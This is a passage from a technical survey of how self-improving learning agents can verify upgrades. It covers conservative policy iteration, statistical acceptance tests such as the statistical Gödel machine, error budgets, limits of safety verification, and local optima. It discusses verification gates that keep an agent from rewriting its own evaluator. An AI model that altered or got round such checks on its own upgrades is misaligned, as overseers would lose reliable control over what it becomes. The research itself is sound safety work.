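In exchange, conservative policy iteration has a better guarantee about its final policy. Both methods can stop short of the optimum by some multiple of $\epsilon$, which depends on how well the restart distribution covers the states that matter. For the conservative method, these are only the states that the optimal policy visits. If the optimal policy spends 2% of its time in a state to which the restart distribution gives 1%, the multiple contains a factor of at least 2. The ordinary method's guarantee depends on coverage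 of every state that any sequence of policies could reach, so its factor can be infinite even when the conservative method's is small.

Even the better guarantee is too loose to be useful at these settings. With perfect coverage, it permits a loss of $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 8, when the largest possible loss is 1. Lowering this bound to 0.1 requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.000125 and up to 4.4 billion rounds.

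A third method, policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), gets nearly the same guarantee at the fast rate. Bagnell and colleagues introduced it in 2003 for tasks of fixed length, and Scherrer extended it to tasks without a fixed end. PSDP builds a sequence of policies from back to front. In each round, it looks for the policy that makes the best single decision if the existing sequence takes over afterwards, and puts that policy at the front. After three rounds, the agent follows the third policy for one decision, then the second, then the first.

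PSDP avoids the problem that forces conservative policy iteration to take tiny steps. An ordinary greedy policy is chosen on the assumption that the incumbent will make all later decisions, but then makes those decisions itself. Under PSDP, each new policy acts only once before handing over to policies that the learner has already evaluated. PSDP's guarantee for the final policy is worse than conservative policy iteration's only by a factor of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and it needs about as many rounds as ordinary policy iteration.

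PSDP, like conservative policy iteration, has to store every policy it has produced. A variant keeps only the last $m$ policies and loops through them, which saves memory but weakens the guarantee. The intermediate versions are a bigger problem for an agent that stays in use while it upgrades itself. Conservative policy iteration guarantees that each version is better than the one before. The bounds for PSDP limit the loss only after enough rounds, and a sequence of three policies plans only three decisions ahead, so it may be much worse than a decent policy already in use. The agent could build the sequence offline and keep using its current policy until the sequence is finished, but that would be one large upgrade instead of a series of small ones. Requiring an improvement at every step seems to cause most of the slowness.

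Scherrer notes that people often run conservative policy iteration with a fixed mixing weight such as 0.1. This works well and takes about 920 rounds in the example, but Scherrer's bound for it relies on the same stronger coverage condition as the ordinary method and does not guarantee that every step is an improvement.

More steps also mean more data if each step needs a fresh batch. In *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021) studied an earlier algorithm that makes small policy updates while exploring. Its data requirement grows as $1/\epsilon^{11}$, where $\epsilon$ is now the final distance from the optimum, so halving the distance takes 2,048 times as much data. With their own algorithm, halving the distance takes 8 times as much. It plans less often, uses sharper error estimates, and reuses each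 batch for many updates by importance sampling, which works because successive policies are close together. Neither algorithm certifies individual updates, and doing so would take separate test data.

### Evidence for a single upgrade

Suppose that a test runs candidate and incumbent on the same $n$ fresh tasks, each scored between 0 and 1, and averages the differences. The test accepts if the average exceeds Hoeffding's margin, $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta_k)/n}$, where $\delta_k$ is this test's share of the error budget. If the candidate's true gain is $\mu$, the average will be at least $\mu - \sqrt{2\log(1/\beta)/n}$ with probability $1-\beta$. The candidate therefore passes with at least that probability if

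$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\log(1/\delta_k)} + \sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

Wu and colleagues give this formula for their statistical Gödel machine. With $\delta_k = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, detecting a gain of 0.10 takes about 1,800 paired trials, and detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 180,000. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, since Hoeffding's margin assumes the noisiest possible scores. They are still far below the millions of visits per state and action that SPIBB's theorem requires, because the test evaluates only one finished candidate. The trials involve running the candidate. If the agent has only logs of the incumbent, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

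The number of trials a test needs depends much more on the size of the gain than on the test's share of the error probability. If the total error probability $\delta$ is 0.05 and the $k$th test is allotted $\delta/(k(k+1))$, the tenth test needs about 3,300 trials to detect a gain of 0.10, and the hundredth needs about 4,500. Detecting a gain one tenth as large takes 100 times as many trials. The 200 validation tasks in the TRUST experiments are enough to detect only gains of about 0.30 or more, even at an error probability of 0.05.

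A tolerance greatly reduces the number of trials the test needs. If the candidate may be up to 0.05 worse, a true gain of 0.01 puts it 0.06 above the requirement, and 5,000 trials are enough instead of 180,000. The tolerance also brings the risk described in the previous section, that many small permitted losses add up.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in the general case, any method for learning a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum from a fixed log needs an amount of data that grows at least as $1/\epsilon^2$. The amount also grows with the number of states and with how poorly the log covers the optimal policy. An agent that only needs to improve may need much less data. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, point out that the optimal policy has to make the right choice even for people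 for whom the choice makes little difference. If a treatment changes outcomes by 0.5 in one group and by 0.01 in another, finding the right choice for the second group takes about 2,500 times as much data, but treating the first group correctly is already an improvement.

They also prove that, for algorithms that satisfy a certain monotonicity condition, learning that an improvement exists can take substantially less data than finding it. An agent that knows only that an improvement exists has a reason to collect more evidence, but not yet to change itself.

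### One large upgrade or ten small ones

The sample-size formula implies that if an agent splits an upgrade into $k$ equal steps, the total number of trials grows as $k^3$, though none of these papers works this out. If the full upgrade gains 0.10, each step gains $0.10/k$, so each of the $k$ tests needs $k^2$ times as many trials as one test of the full upgrade.

This assumes that the differences between old and new scores are as noisy for a small step as for a large one, but they are often less noisy. If each step changes the outcome on only $1/k$ as many tasks, the scores are tied on all the others, and the variance of the difference falls to about $1/k$ of what it was. A test that uses the measured variance then needs only $k$ times as many trials per step, so the total grows as $k^2$.

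| Number of steps | Gain per step | Total trials, noise unchanged | Total trials, each step changes $1/k$ of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 8 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.02 | 125 times | 25 times |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 times | 100 times |

With the figures above, ten steps take 1.8 million trials instead of 1,800 if the noise stays the same, even before the agent divides its error probability among the tests. Small steps therefore take more trials to verify, even though the theorems about step size show that they are easier to bound in advance.

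The comparison can reverse if the evidence comes from logs. Take the dosing policies from the section on testing, with 21 doses a week and every return equal to 1. Moving the probability of the larger dose from 0.1 to 0.5 in one upgrade required 830 billion logged weeks for a standard error of 0.05. Four upgrades of 0.1 each, with a new log after every one, need about 5,500 weeks in total for the same standard error. Each step has a quarter of the gain, so its standard error should be a quarter as large, which raises the total to about 88,000 weeks. A thousand patients could supply that in under two years, but the agent must put every intermediate version into use to collect the next log.

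An agent that can run trials that use few resources does better if it develops several small changes offline and tests them together. However, the test will not detect a harmful change if the benefits of the other changes outweigh the harm.

### Tests that stop early and share scores

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes evidence when the answer is obvious. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that can stop at any time. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and ignores tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent are both right or both wrong. On each remaining task it bets half the current stake on the candidate, so the stake is multiplied by 1.5 if only the candidate is right and by 0.5 if only the incumbent is. The agent adopts the candidate when the stake reaches 20, which can happen after as few as eight wins in a row. If the candidate is no better, the chance of ever reaching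 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often one checks the stake.

In experiments with small language models that edited their own prompts to solve school mathematics problems, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal was the one large improvement available. The test accepted that removal in every run and accepted no other edits. The usual rule of keeping any edit with a higher score accepted three or more edits per run, 30–42% of which brought no real gain. The test also needed fewer evaluations for one of the models, 1,712 against 2,080. When the planted instruction did less damage, removing it gained only 0.18, and the test achieved an average gain of 0.14.

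The guarantee covers each decision separately, not the whole series. A version that adjusted for the number of tests missed the real improvement entirely at a strict setting. The size of the bet also limits which improvements the test can detect. When each bet is half the stake, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements, so a candidate that wins 60% will usually fail however long the test runs.

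Agents often propose several candidates at a time, and testing them together can further reduce the number of evaluations. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that rewrote its own prompt in rounds of eight candidates. Scoring the incumbent and all eight on 3,000 tasks takes 27,000 evaluations. The paper's method scores the incumbent at most once per task and uses the result for all eight comparisons. It also takes the tasks in random order, so that it can stop as soon as it has enough evidence to decide the round. Finally, it uses earlier rounds to predict each difference in score between a candidate and the incumbent, and tests only the error in that prediction. A bad prediction increases the number of evaluations needed but does not affect the guarantee, provided the method finalizes the prediction before drawing the order of the tasks.

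In six recorded series of eight rounds, the method reached a decision after 19.4% of the evaluations on average, with no wrong decisions in 384 replays. In 41 of the 48 rounds, the right decision was to reject every candidate. With the same budget, an agent using this test ran twelve rounds and finished with 92.4% accuracy on a mathematics test, while one using full evaluation ran four rounds and finished with 86.5%. An agent that judged candidates on three mathematics tasks and a few control tasks accepted 22 edits, 18 of which did not meet the requirement, and ended slightly below its starting level.

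The certificate covers only the fixed set of tasks, although the final prompts also gained an average of 4.9 points on new mathematics problems. Much of the evidence that simpler schemes need thus goes into measuring the same scores repeatedly.

### The statistical Gödel machine

The statistical Gödel machine of Wu and colleagues combines a test of this kind with an error budget for the agent's lifetime. The agent may generate and screen candidates by any method. After choosing one, but before seeing any test results, it freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule, and reserves a share of the error budget. It then collects fresh paired trials and installs the candidate only if it passes the test. Restarting the program does not restore a used share. No candidate may change the evaluator, the access to test data or the record of the budget, so unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine,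 this one cannot rewrite its own verifier.

Wu and colleagues first tried the rule on a small numerical problem. The agent chose how finely to divide an interval when computing 36 integrals, and its score was the share it computed to within a given tolerance. It began with 16 subintervals, could use between 8 and 64, and considered one change in each of 40 rounds. The results are averages over 2,000 runs.

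| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a screen of eight pairs | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also test each candidate at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Never change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The machine eliminated the false acceptances, all of which had occurred in runs with at least one harmful change, but it used almost nine times as many evaluations as the screen alone. Its final score was less than two points higher, presumably because later changes often undid earlier mistakes. Testing each candidate at 5%, with no lifetime budget, did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. With a stricter numerical tolerance, even the screen made no mistakes. All the rules that allowed changes then reached the same score, although the machine used three times as many evaluations as the screen.

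A second set of simulations was less favourable. Candidates could be good, useless or harmful. Each trial gave a noisy result of +1 or −1, and a test could use at most 512 trials. In two of the four settings, progress made further large gains more likely.

| Large gains | Progress makes them likelier | Good upgrades accepted, each test at 5% | Good upgrades accepted, lifetime budget | Final utility, each test at 5% | Final utility, lifetime budget |
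|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 5.36 | 5.03 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 7.54 | 7.09 | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| 0.10 | No | 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | Yes | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The lifetime budget lowered the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3.4% and 4% to 0.2% or less. At least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs in which the only falsely accepted upgrades had no effect. Testing each candidate at 5% had let through a harmful upgrade in at most one run out of 2,000. The stricter guarantee therefore prevented almost no harm here, and where gains were small it reduced the agent's progress by three quarters.

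Wu and colleagues then calculated that a candidate with a gain of 0.10 has a 28.7% chance of passing if the test may err 5% of the time, and a 4.6% chance at the tenth test under the lifetime budget. These chances are low partly because the test bets a fifth of its stake each time, and at a gain of 0.10 the stake tends to shrink very slightly. A better test could help, but no valid test with 512 trials and the tenth test's error share could detect the gain more than 14.6% of the time. The sample-size formula also gives a requirement of about 3,300 trials, far more than 512.

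They also ran the machine on an image classifier that recognizes 100 kinds of object. In each of two rounds, the program trained three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates, picked the copy that performed best on development images, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 draws from a separate pool.

The first candidate was right where the incumbent was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times. The machine installed the candidate, and accuracy on a third set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the incumbent on the development images, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the test, so the machine rejected it. On the third set of images, it was 0.04 points better than the incumbent. If that is its true gain, a test would need roughly two million comparisons to detect it reliably.

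Two attempts are too few to show how often the machine errs over a long series, but they help show how much the time needed to gather evidence varies. Both tests together took about a minute of computing, compared with four hours of training. For an insulin controller, each trial takes a day of a patient's life, so the same number of comparisons would be infeasible.

### Good upgrades that do not pass

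Cai and colleagues further evaluated modifications that their own validation test had rejected. A language-model agent for Python data-science problems generated 288 modifications to its own code. The target was a gain of at least 0.05 from tasks the agent had previously failed, with limited changes on the rest. In repeated runs on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the modifications seemed to meet the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. The validation test used 48 tasks and accepted two of the modifications.

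Some of the others may only have looked good by chance, but at least one was a real improvement. Its estimated gain in validation was 0.146, well above the target, but the lower confidence bound was 0.038, so the test rejected it. Later runs on the separate tasks showed, with 95% confidence, an overall gain there of at least 0.055.

An acceptance rule can also reject every upgrade once the agent is good enough. The first rule that Cai and colleagues propose limits how much a candidate may change results on tasks the agent already solves, then counts the whole allowance as a loss. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of its tasks, the allowance is 0.05 and the measurement error is 0.02. No candidate can pass once expected reward reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.935, because the remaining possible gain is too small to cover the assumed loss. Their second rule instead subtracts the losses measured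 for each candidate, so it can accept a harmless improvement above that level. The ceiling comes from how the first rule counts losses, so an agent that stalls there may still have good upgrades available.

Gains get harder to verify as the agent's expected reward nears the maximum. Let $u$ be the distance between the two, and $Z$ the agent's failure rate. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any reliable test of a candidate that would halve this distance needs at least $Z/(10u)$ runs on average. This minimum doubles each time $u$ halves. With $Z = 0.2$, it is only 2 runs at $u = 0.01$ and 200 at $u = 0.0001$, which is too low to plan with. The number of runs their own rule needs grows roughly as $1/u^2$.

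### Whether upgrades must eventually stop

Feng and colleagues worry that an error budget eventually runs low, and Wu and colleagues prove a precise version of this. Suppose the $k$-th test's share of the budget, $\delta_k$, is fixed before the test, the shares add up to at most $\delta$, and no set of test results is more than $C$ times as likely under the candidate's true performance as it would be if the candidate were worthless. A worthless candidate passes the $k$-th test with probability at most $\delta_k$, so a good one passes with probability at most $C\delta_k$. Summed over all tests, the expected number of acceptances is at most $C\delta$. With probability 1, the agent therefore adopts only finitely many upgrades, even if it proposes them forever.

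If every trial gives +1 or −1 and no test uses more than $N$ trials, $C$ is at most $2^N$. With ten trials per test and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent can expect to accept at most 51 upgrades ever. With 512 trials, the limit has 153 digits, which is too large to matter in practice. Wu and colleagues state that the result does not predict when an agent will stop.

The result no longer applies if the evidence per test can grow, even slowly. By the sample-size formula, detecting a gain of 0.10 takes about 1,800 trials at an error probability of 0.05, and about 9,300 at the millionth test of the series $\delta/(k(k+1))$. An agent that can run five times as many trials can therefore keep accepting gains of that size for a very long time. The result also may not apply to methods that share evidence between tests, or that control lifetime error without fixed shares that add up, though each needs its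 own proof. Starting a new error budget avoids the result too, but gives up the original lifetime guarantee. For most agents, the shrinking of available gains is probably a more serious obstacle than the shrinking of error shares.

Scrivens (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. In that paper, the gate judges each modification by measurable features whose values overlap between safe and unsafe modifications. If the gate accepts an unsafe modification in round $n$ with probability $\delta_n$, it accepts a safe one with probability at most a constant times $\delta_n^b$, for some power $b$ below 1. When $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^2$, as in the budget above, and the overlap is substantial enough, the expected number of safe modifications that pass is finite. This result does not cover some budgets that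 shrink more slowly, such as $1/(n \log^2 n)$, even though their sum is also finite.

Scrivens also calculates a limit for a finite series. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe modifications follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, and the error shares over a million rounds add up to 1. Even if all million proposals were safe, the gate could accept only about 87. With a separation of five standard deviations, the limit rises to almost 600,000. If the separation comes from averaging independent trials, going from one to five takes 25 times as many trials, so the limit mainly describes gates with weak evidence about each candidate.

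Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that never accepts an unsafe modification and so uses up no error budget. It accepts any change to the agent's parameters that is smaller than $m/L$, where $m$ is the original version's safety margin and $L$ limits how fast behaviour can change with the parameters. If half of a million proposals are that small, it accepts all 500,000 of them. However, acceptance doesn't certify that a change improves the agent, only that it is safe. In a test on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens counted a modification as safe if the model's perplexity, which rises as its predictions of text get worse, stayed below twice its original value. An agent could accept half a million such changes and end up with almost twice its original perplexity.

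## Whether small safe steps get trapped in local optima

An agent with plenty of evidence may still stop improving because no single change helps, even though a much better version exists. Whether this happens depends more on which changes the agent may make and which states it tests them from than on the size of the steps.

### When there is no trap

Suppose the agent knows the exact value of every state and may choose its action in each state freely. It can then improve any policy that is not optimal by changing its action in a single state. This result is the policy improvement theorem. It follows from the formula for the true change in performance given earlier. If the new policy $\pi'$ differs from $\pi$ only by taking action $a'$ in state $s$, that formula reduces to

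$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = N \cdot A_\pi(s, a')$$

where $N$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ under the new policy, with later visits counting for less. If the advantage $A_\pi(s,a')$ is positive, the change cannot lower performance from any starting point, because $N$ is never negative. From $s$ itself it raises performance, because $N$ is at least 1 there. If no action in any state has a positive advantage, the full formula shows that no other policy does better, so $\pi$ is already optimal.

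Each such change raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so the agent never returns to an earlier policy. If there are finitely many states and actions, it must eventually reach an optimal policy. Limiting the step size slows the agent down but does not trap it, because moving even 1% of the probability to the better action has a positive expected advantage of $0.01 \cdot A_\pi(s,a')$.

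### An improvement that the test cannot detect

The theorem guarantees a gain from the changed state, but not from the state in which the agent normally starts. Take an agent that starts in state 1, where it can stop and earn 0.6 or go on to state 2. In state 2 the old action pays 0.4 and the new one 0.9. The incumbent stops in state 1, and its policy for state 2 is the old action. Without discounting, the four possible policies perform as follows:

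| State 1 | State 2 | Performance from state 1 | Performance from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Old action | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Go on | Old action | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stop | New action | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Go on | New action | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Changing state 1 alone lowers performance to 0.4. Changing state 2 alone doesn't affect performance measured from the start, because the agent never reaches state 2 and $N$ is zero. No number of trials from state 1 can reveal the improvement. A rule that requires strict improvement rejects both changes and keeps the agent at 0.6 forever.

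A rule that accepts neutral changes lets the agent escape. If each proposal switches the action in one of the two states at random, the agent reaches 0.9 after six proposals on average, including some that undo earlier ones. But the rule doesn't favor neutral changes that lead to improvement, so it would just as readily accept an action in state 2 that earns no reward. If the agent had to choose correctly between two actions in each of ten unvisited states, it would have to find the one combination in 1,024 that works by chance.

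Accepting ties could also let two versions with equal scores replace each other forever. Hamm and Zhang reject ties to prevent this, but their rule also blocks the neutral step that the agent needs here.

Testing from state 2 is more reliable. If half of the trials start in each state, average performance is 0.5 for the incumbent, 0.75 after the change in state 2, and 0.9 after both changes. Each change now strictly improves the average, and performance from the ordinary start never falls.

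### Two components that have to change together

Suppose an agent has one component that writes notes and another that reads them, and that a new note format is better than the old one.

| Writer | Reader | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.6 |
| New | Old | 0.4 |
| Old | New | 0.5 |
| New | New | 0.9 |

Either change alone lowers performance, so no sequence of single changes can reach 0.9 without making performance worse along the way. Accepting neutral changes does not help, since there are none. The policy improvement theorem does not apply because each reader treats all notes the same way, so the agent cannot choose freely in every state. A backward-compatible reader, which recognized both formats, would score 0.6 with the old writer. Adopting it would be a neutral first step, as in the previous example, and switching to the new writer would then raise performance to 0.9.

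Smaller steps do not help either. If each component independently uses its new version with probability $\alpha$, performance is

$$0.6 - 0.3\alpha + 0.6\alpha^2$$

Performance falls to 0.5625 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and does not exceed 0.6 until $\alpha$ passes 0.5. If a single random draw switches both components together, performance is $0.6 + 0.3\alpha$, which rises from the first step. The agent therefore escapes the local optimum if it may blend whole versions, but gets stuck if it may only adjust each component separately.

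### States the agent stops visiting

A state can slow learning even if the agent sometimes reaches it. Kakade and Langford describe a problem with two states, $i$ and $j$, in which a policy gradient learner at first spends 80% of its time in $i$ and 20% in $j$. It learns to stay in $i$ more often, which raises its reward, but it then visits $j$ less and learns more slowly what to do there. The share of time it spends in $j$ falls as low as $10^{-7}$, and its average reward stays flat for a long time. At that rate, a dosing controller that injects three times a day would reach the state about once in 9,000 years.

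The learner might eventually leave the plateau, so it is not strictly a local optimum, but few agents could wait that long. A test that accepts only improvements would not have prevented the problem, because each step towards the plateau was an improvement. Kakade and Langford add that a learner with no data from $j$ will estimate the slope of performance as zero, which is nearly right in size but gives no information about which direction would improve performance.

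In another of their examples, 50 states form a chain with the goal at one end, and two of the three actions in each state lead away from it. A policy that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and no method that learns only from its own runs can improve before then. Importance sampling does not solve this, because the weights on runs from a policy that reaches the goal quickly would have to be exponentially large.

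Kakade and Langford's remedy is the restart distribution, which lets the learner begin trials in states it would seldom reach by itself. The half-and-half trials in the two-state example are a simple case. Someone must be able to put the system into a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible with a patient. Kakade and Langford point out that this requires less than knowing how every action affects the environment, but much more than learning from a single run that nobody can reset.

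The remedy can also conflict with the no-worse guarantee. Kakade and Langford concluded that, in general, it is not possible for every update to improve performance from both the restart distribution and the ordinary start. They suggest giving the ordinary start some weight in the restart distribution. Joint improvement is then possible unless only small advantages remain in the states the agent usually visits, which is the situation on a plateau. An agent that must do no worse from its ordinary start therefore needs a separate test for that.

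### How good a local optimum can be

As noted earlier, the quality of the final policy depends on how well the restart distribution covers the important states. The mismatch constant measures this:

$$C = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Here $d^*(s)$ is the share of time an optimal policy spends in state $s$, again with later visits counting for less, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of trials that start there. In the two-state example, the optimal policy spends half its time in each state. If half the trials start in state 2, $C$ is 1. If 1% do, it is 50, and if none do, it is infinite. Kakade and Langford note that a fairly even restart distribution works best when the optimal policy visits a large part of the state space.

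Scherrer and Geist (2014), in *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration*, used this constant to prove that some local optima are good overall. They assume that the set of permitted policies is convex, which means that the agent may blend any two of them. A policy is a local optimum to within $\epsilon$ if blending in a little of any other permitted policy raises performance, measured from the restart distribution, at a rate of at most $\epsilon$. Its distance from the best possible policy is then limited:

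$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{E}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon\right)$$

The constant $E$ measures how restricted the set is. It is the largest possible gap between the fully greedy policy and the best permitted one in the gain from a single decision, averaged over the visited states. If the set contains every policy, $E$ is zero. An exact local optimum is then also global, provided the restart distribution includes every state.

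The result is sensitive to small restrictions. With returns between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.95$, $C = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the maximum loss is 0.04 if $E = 0$ but 0.84 if $E = 0.001$.

Convexity is a strong assumption too. If one policy draws doses from a bell curve around 8 units and another from one around 12, their blend has two peaks, so it is not a bell curve. Neural-network policies also generally fail the condition, and Scherrer and Geist regard finding a useful parameterization that satisfies it as an open problem. Conservative policy iteration satisfies it by storing old versions and blending them, which is a good reason to accept the extra storage. In the example of the writer and the reader, the single random draw has the same effect. Blending in the new pair raises performance at a rate of 0.3, so the old pair is no longer a local optimum.

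Scherrer and Geist also compared small and large steps in 18 kinds of randomly generated environments, with 30 environments of each kind and 30 runs in each environment. One learner mixed 10% of the greedy policy into its own at every step, while the other switched to the greedy policy completely. The learner that took small steps came closer to the optimum on average, and its results varied less. Neither learner certified its steps, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that small steps are especially likely to get stuck in local optima.

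The way a program stores its policy can create further obstacles. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) gives the example of a model whose output is $\theta^2$ when it should be 1. At $\theta = 0$ the slope is zero, so a learner that follows the slope never moves. Any nearby value would be slightly better, but a step to 0.1 raises the output only to 0.01. A learner that changes the output directly avoids this problem. Conservative policy iteration does this by blending policies instead of their parameters.

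Poor coverage also means the learner needs more data. Agarwal and colleagues proved that their version of conservative policy iteration comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, apart from a term for restrictions like $E$, after a number of runs that grows as $C^3/\epsilon^3$. If the restart distribution covers the important states half as well, the learner may need eight times as many runs.

### Actions that disappear from the log

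An agent that learns only from its log can cut itself off from a good action. SPIBB permits changes only where the log has enough records. It was designed for a single log, and Simão and colleagues listed repeated updates as future work. SPIBB's two variants treat rarely tried actions very differently over several rounds.

Under $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, a rare action keeps the baseline's probability. If that probability is 0.1 and the agent visits the state 100 times per round, the action gains about ten records per round and soon passes a threshold of 20. Under $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, the agent may drop the action at once because of a poor estimate. If the new policy then becomes the next baseline, the action's probability is zero and cannot rise under the rule, so no new records arrive to correct the mistake.

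Suppose the rare action succeeds 80% of the time and its well-documented alternative 50%. If the rare action has only one record, there is a 20% chance that the record is a failure, and $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB would then drop the action permanently. With 20 records, the chance that it looks worse than the alternative is below 0.1%. $\Pi_b$-SPIBB can also drop a good action, but only after collecting that many records. Laroche and colleagues recommend $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB for its results on single logs, but note that over repeated rounds it may be better to keep trying the rare actions.

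The softer version by Nadjahi and colleagues can even raise the probability of a rare action. With the error limits and budget of 0.5 from the earlier example, it can move about 0.12 of probability from an action with 400 records to one with a single record.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, argue that always choosing the safest update is short-sighted, because each policy also determines what data the next round will contain. In their model, each user's experience also leads to some number of users in the next round. If that number averages 1.05, a service that starts with 1,000 users can expect about 11,500 after 50 rounds. If it averages 0.95, about 77 are left.

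They proved that when the average number of successors per user stays at 1 or below, the service will almost certainly lose all its users eventually, unless every user always brings exactly one. A guarantee of doing no worse than the incumbent is then worth little, so the agent has a reason to take risks. When the average is above 1, caution makes more sense, because early bad luck could still end a service that would otherwise grow. Laroche and Tachet des Combes recommend running two or more policies side by side, including a safe earlier one, so that the agent can explore while limiting the risk.

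### Safe settings on the far side of a gap

A strict safety requirement can keep the agent from reaching the best version, even if it has good data. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, searches for a system's best settings without ever trying unsafe ones. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes it as allowing no failures.

SafeOpt starts with settings that are known to be safe and assumes that safety changes only gradually between neighbouring settings. If a setting's safety score is at least 0.3 above the limit and the score can change by at most 0.1 per unit, every setting within 3 units is also safe. At each step, the algorithm tries a setting from the safe set that may be the best one or may help enlarge the set.

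This procedure cannot cross an unsafe gap. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on thermoacoustic control, demonstrates this with settings that ranged from 0 to 16, where only those from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 were safe. The best setting was 14. SafeOpt started in the lower safe region and safely found the best setting there, but it never reached 14. It could have found 14 if the initial safe set had included some points nearby.

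Several successors to SafeOpt search more efficiently but still have this limitation. StageOpt first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting in it. GoOSE expands the set only where this may help it reach a promising setting. In experiments reported in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), GoOSE performed better than both SafeOpt and StageOpt. Its advantage was larger with two parameters than with one, because the other methods use trials on irrelevant boundary points, and a two-dimensional region has more of them.

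*GoSafe* (2021) addresses this gap for robots. When it can no longer expand the known safe region, it tries settings from anywhere in the range but starts each trial in a state from which safe settings are known. This lets it find separate safe regions and possibly a better optimum. An untested setting could still do harm, so the approach makes sense only if the robot can return to a known safe setting in time. That may be possible when a robot arm starts to swing too far, but the approach doesn't suit insulin dosing, because a clinic can't take back a dose once it has been given.

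### Testing several changes together

An agent can escape the trap of the writer and the reader by submitting both changes as one candidate, but it has to find the right pair. An agent with 100 components, each with one possible change, has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to consider. Suppose a pair would gain 0.3, as in the example, and the agent divides a total error probability of 0.05 equally among the tests. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, each pair needs about 480 trials to have an 80% chance of passing, so testing all the pairs takes about 2.4 million trials. Testing the 100 single changes for gains of the same size takes about 36,000. Knowing which components interact would make most of the pair tests unnecessary.

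Hamm and Zhang tried larger bundles in simulation. Their editor made ten successive edits, using a rough score to choose each one from 16 drafts, and then submitted the result to the acceptance rule. In a problem where the agent assembles a prompt from short rules, this gained 0.51 after 100 submissions when edits conflicted moderately, compared with 0.17 after 300 submissions of single edits. The bundles took much more work to prepare, at about 160 draft edits and 20,400 rough evaluations per submission. The same editor gained only 0.03 in a different problem, where the agent chooses a set of skills and most skills that help one category hurt others. Bundling does not always get an agent out of a local optimum, especially if each edit in the bundle also has to look like an improvement.

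The agent can do this work in a sandbox, such as a simulator or a copy of the system with no real users. There it can start trials in any state and pass through bad intermediate versions without harming anyone. But the sandbox has to be accurate in the states where the agent has the least real data, so the finished candidate still needs a real test. If the candidate differs greatly from the incumbent, the logs are of little use, as in the two-state example, where the log contains no runs through state 2. The test then has to be a supervised trial.

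### Allowing temporary losses

A tolerance lets an agent pass through a slightly worse version. If the rule permits a loss of 0.1 compared with the original version, the agent can install the new reader first, fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and then rise to 0.9 with the new writer. Because every version is compared with the original, the total loss can never exceed 0.1. But users have to use the worse version in the meantime, and the agent may never find the second change. Nobody knows in advance how large the tolerance has to be.

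Hamm and Zhang's rule would block this route because it requires the average score to rise with every upgrade. Its tolerance applies only to individual task categories. They call a version a premature fixed point if no candidate can pass from it even though the editor could reach a better version. They proved that an agent avoids this outcome if each submission always has some minimum chance of passing. For example, suppose that each accepted edit gains at least 0.01, that 0.30 remains to be gained, and that each submission has at least a 5% chance of passing. If the estimates are accurate, the agent needs at most about 620 submissions on average. The theorem gives no way to check in advance that the chance of passing will stay above zero.

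Their simulations show the downside of allowing a tolerance. The table gives results for the skills problem under the strongest conflict, with the original version as the anchor. As before, a category counts as lost if it falls by more than 20 points.

| Tolerance per category | Average gain | Runs that lost a category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Under 1% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 9% |
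| 0.20 | 0.10 | 72% |
| No check on categories | 0.12 | 82% |

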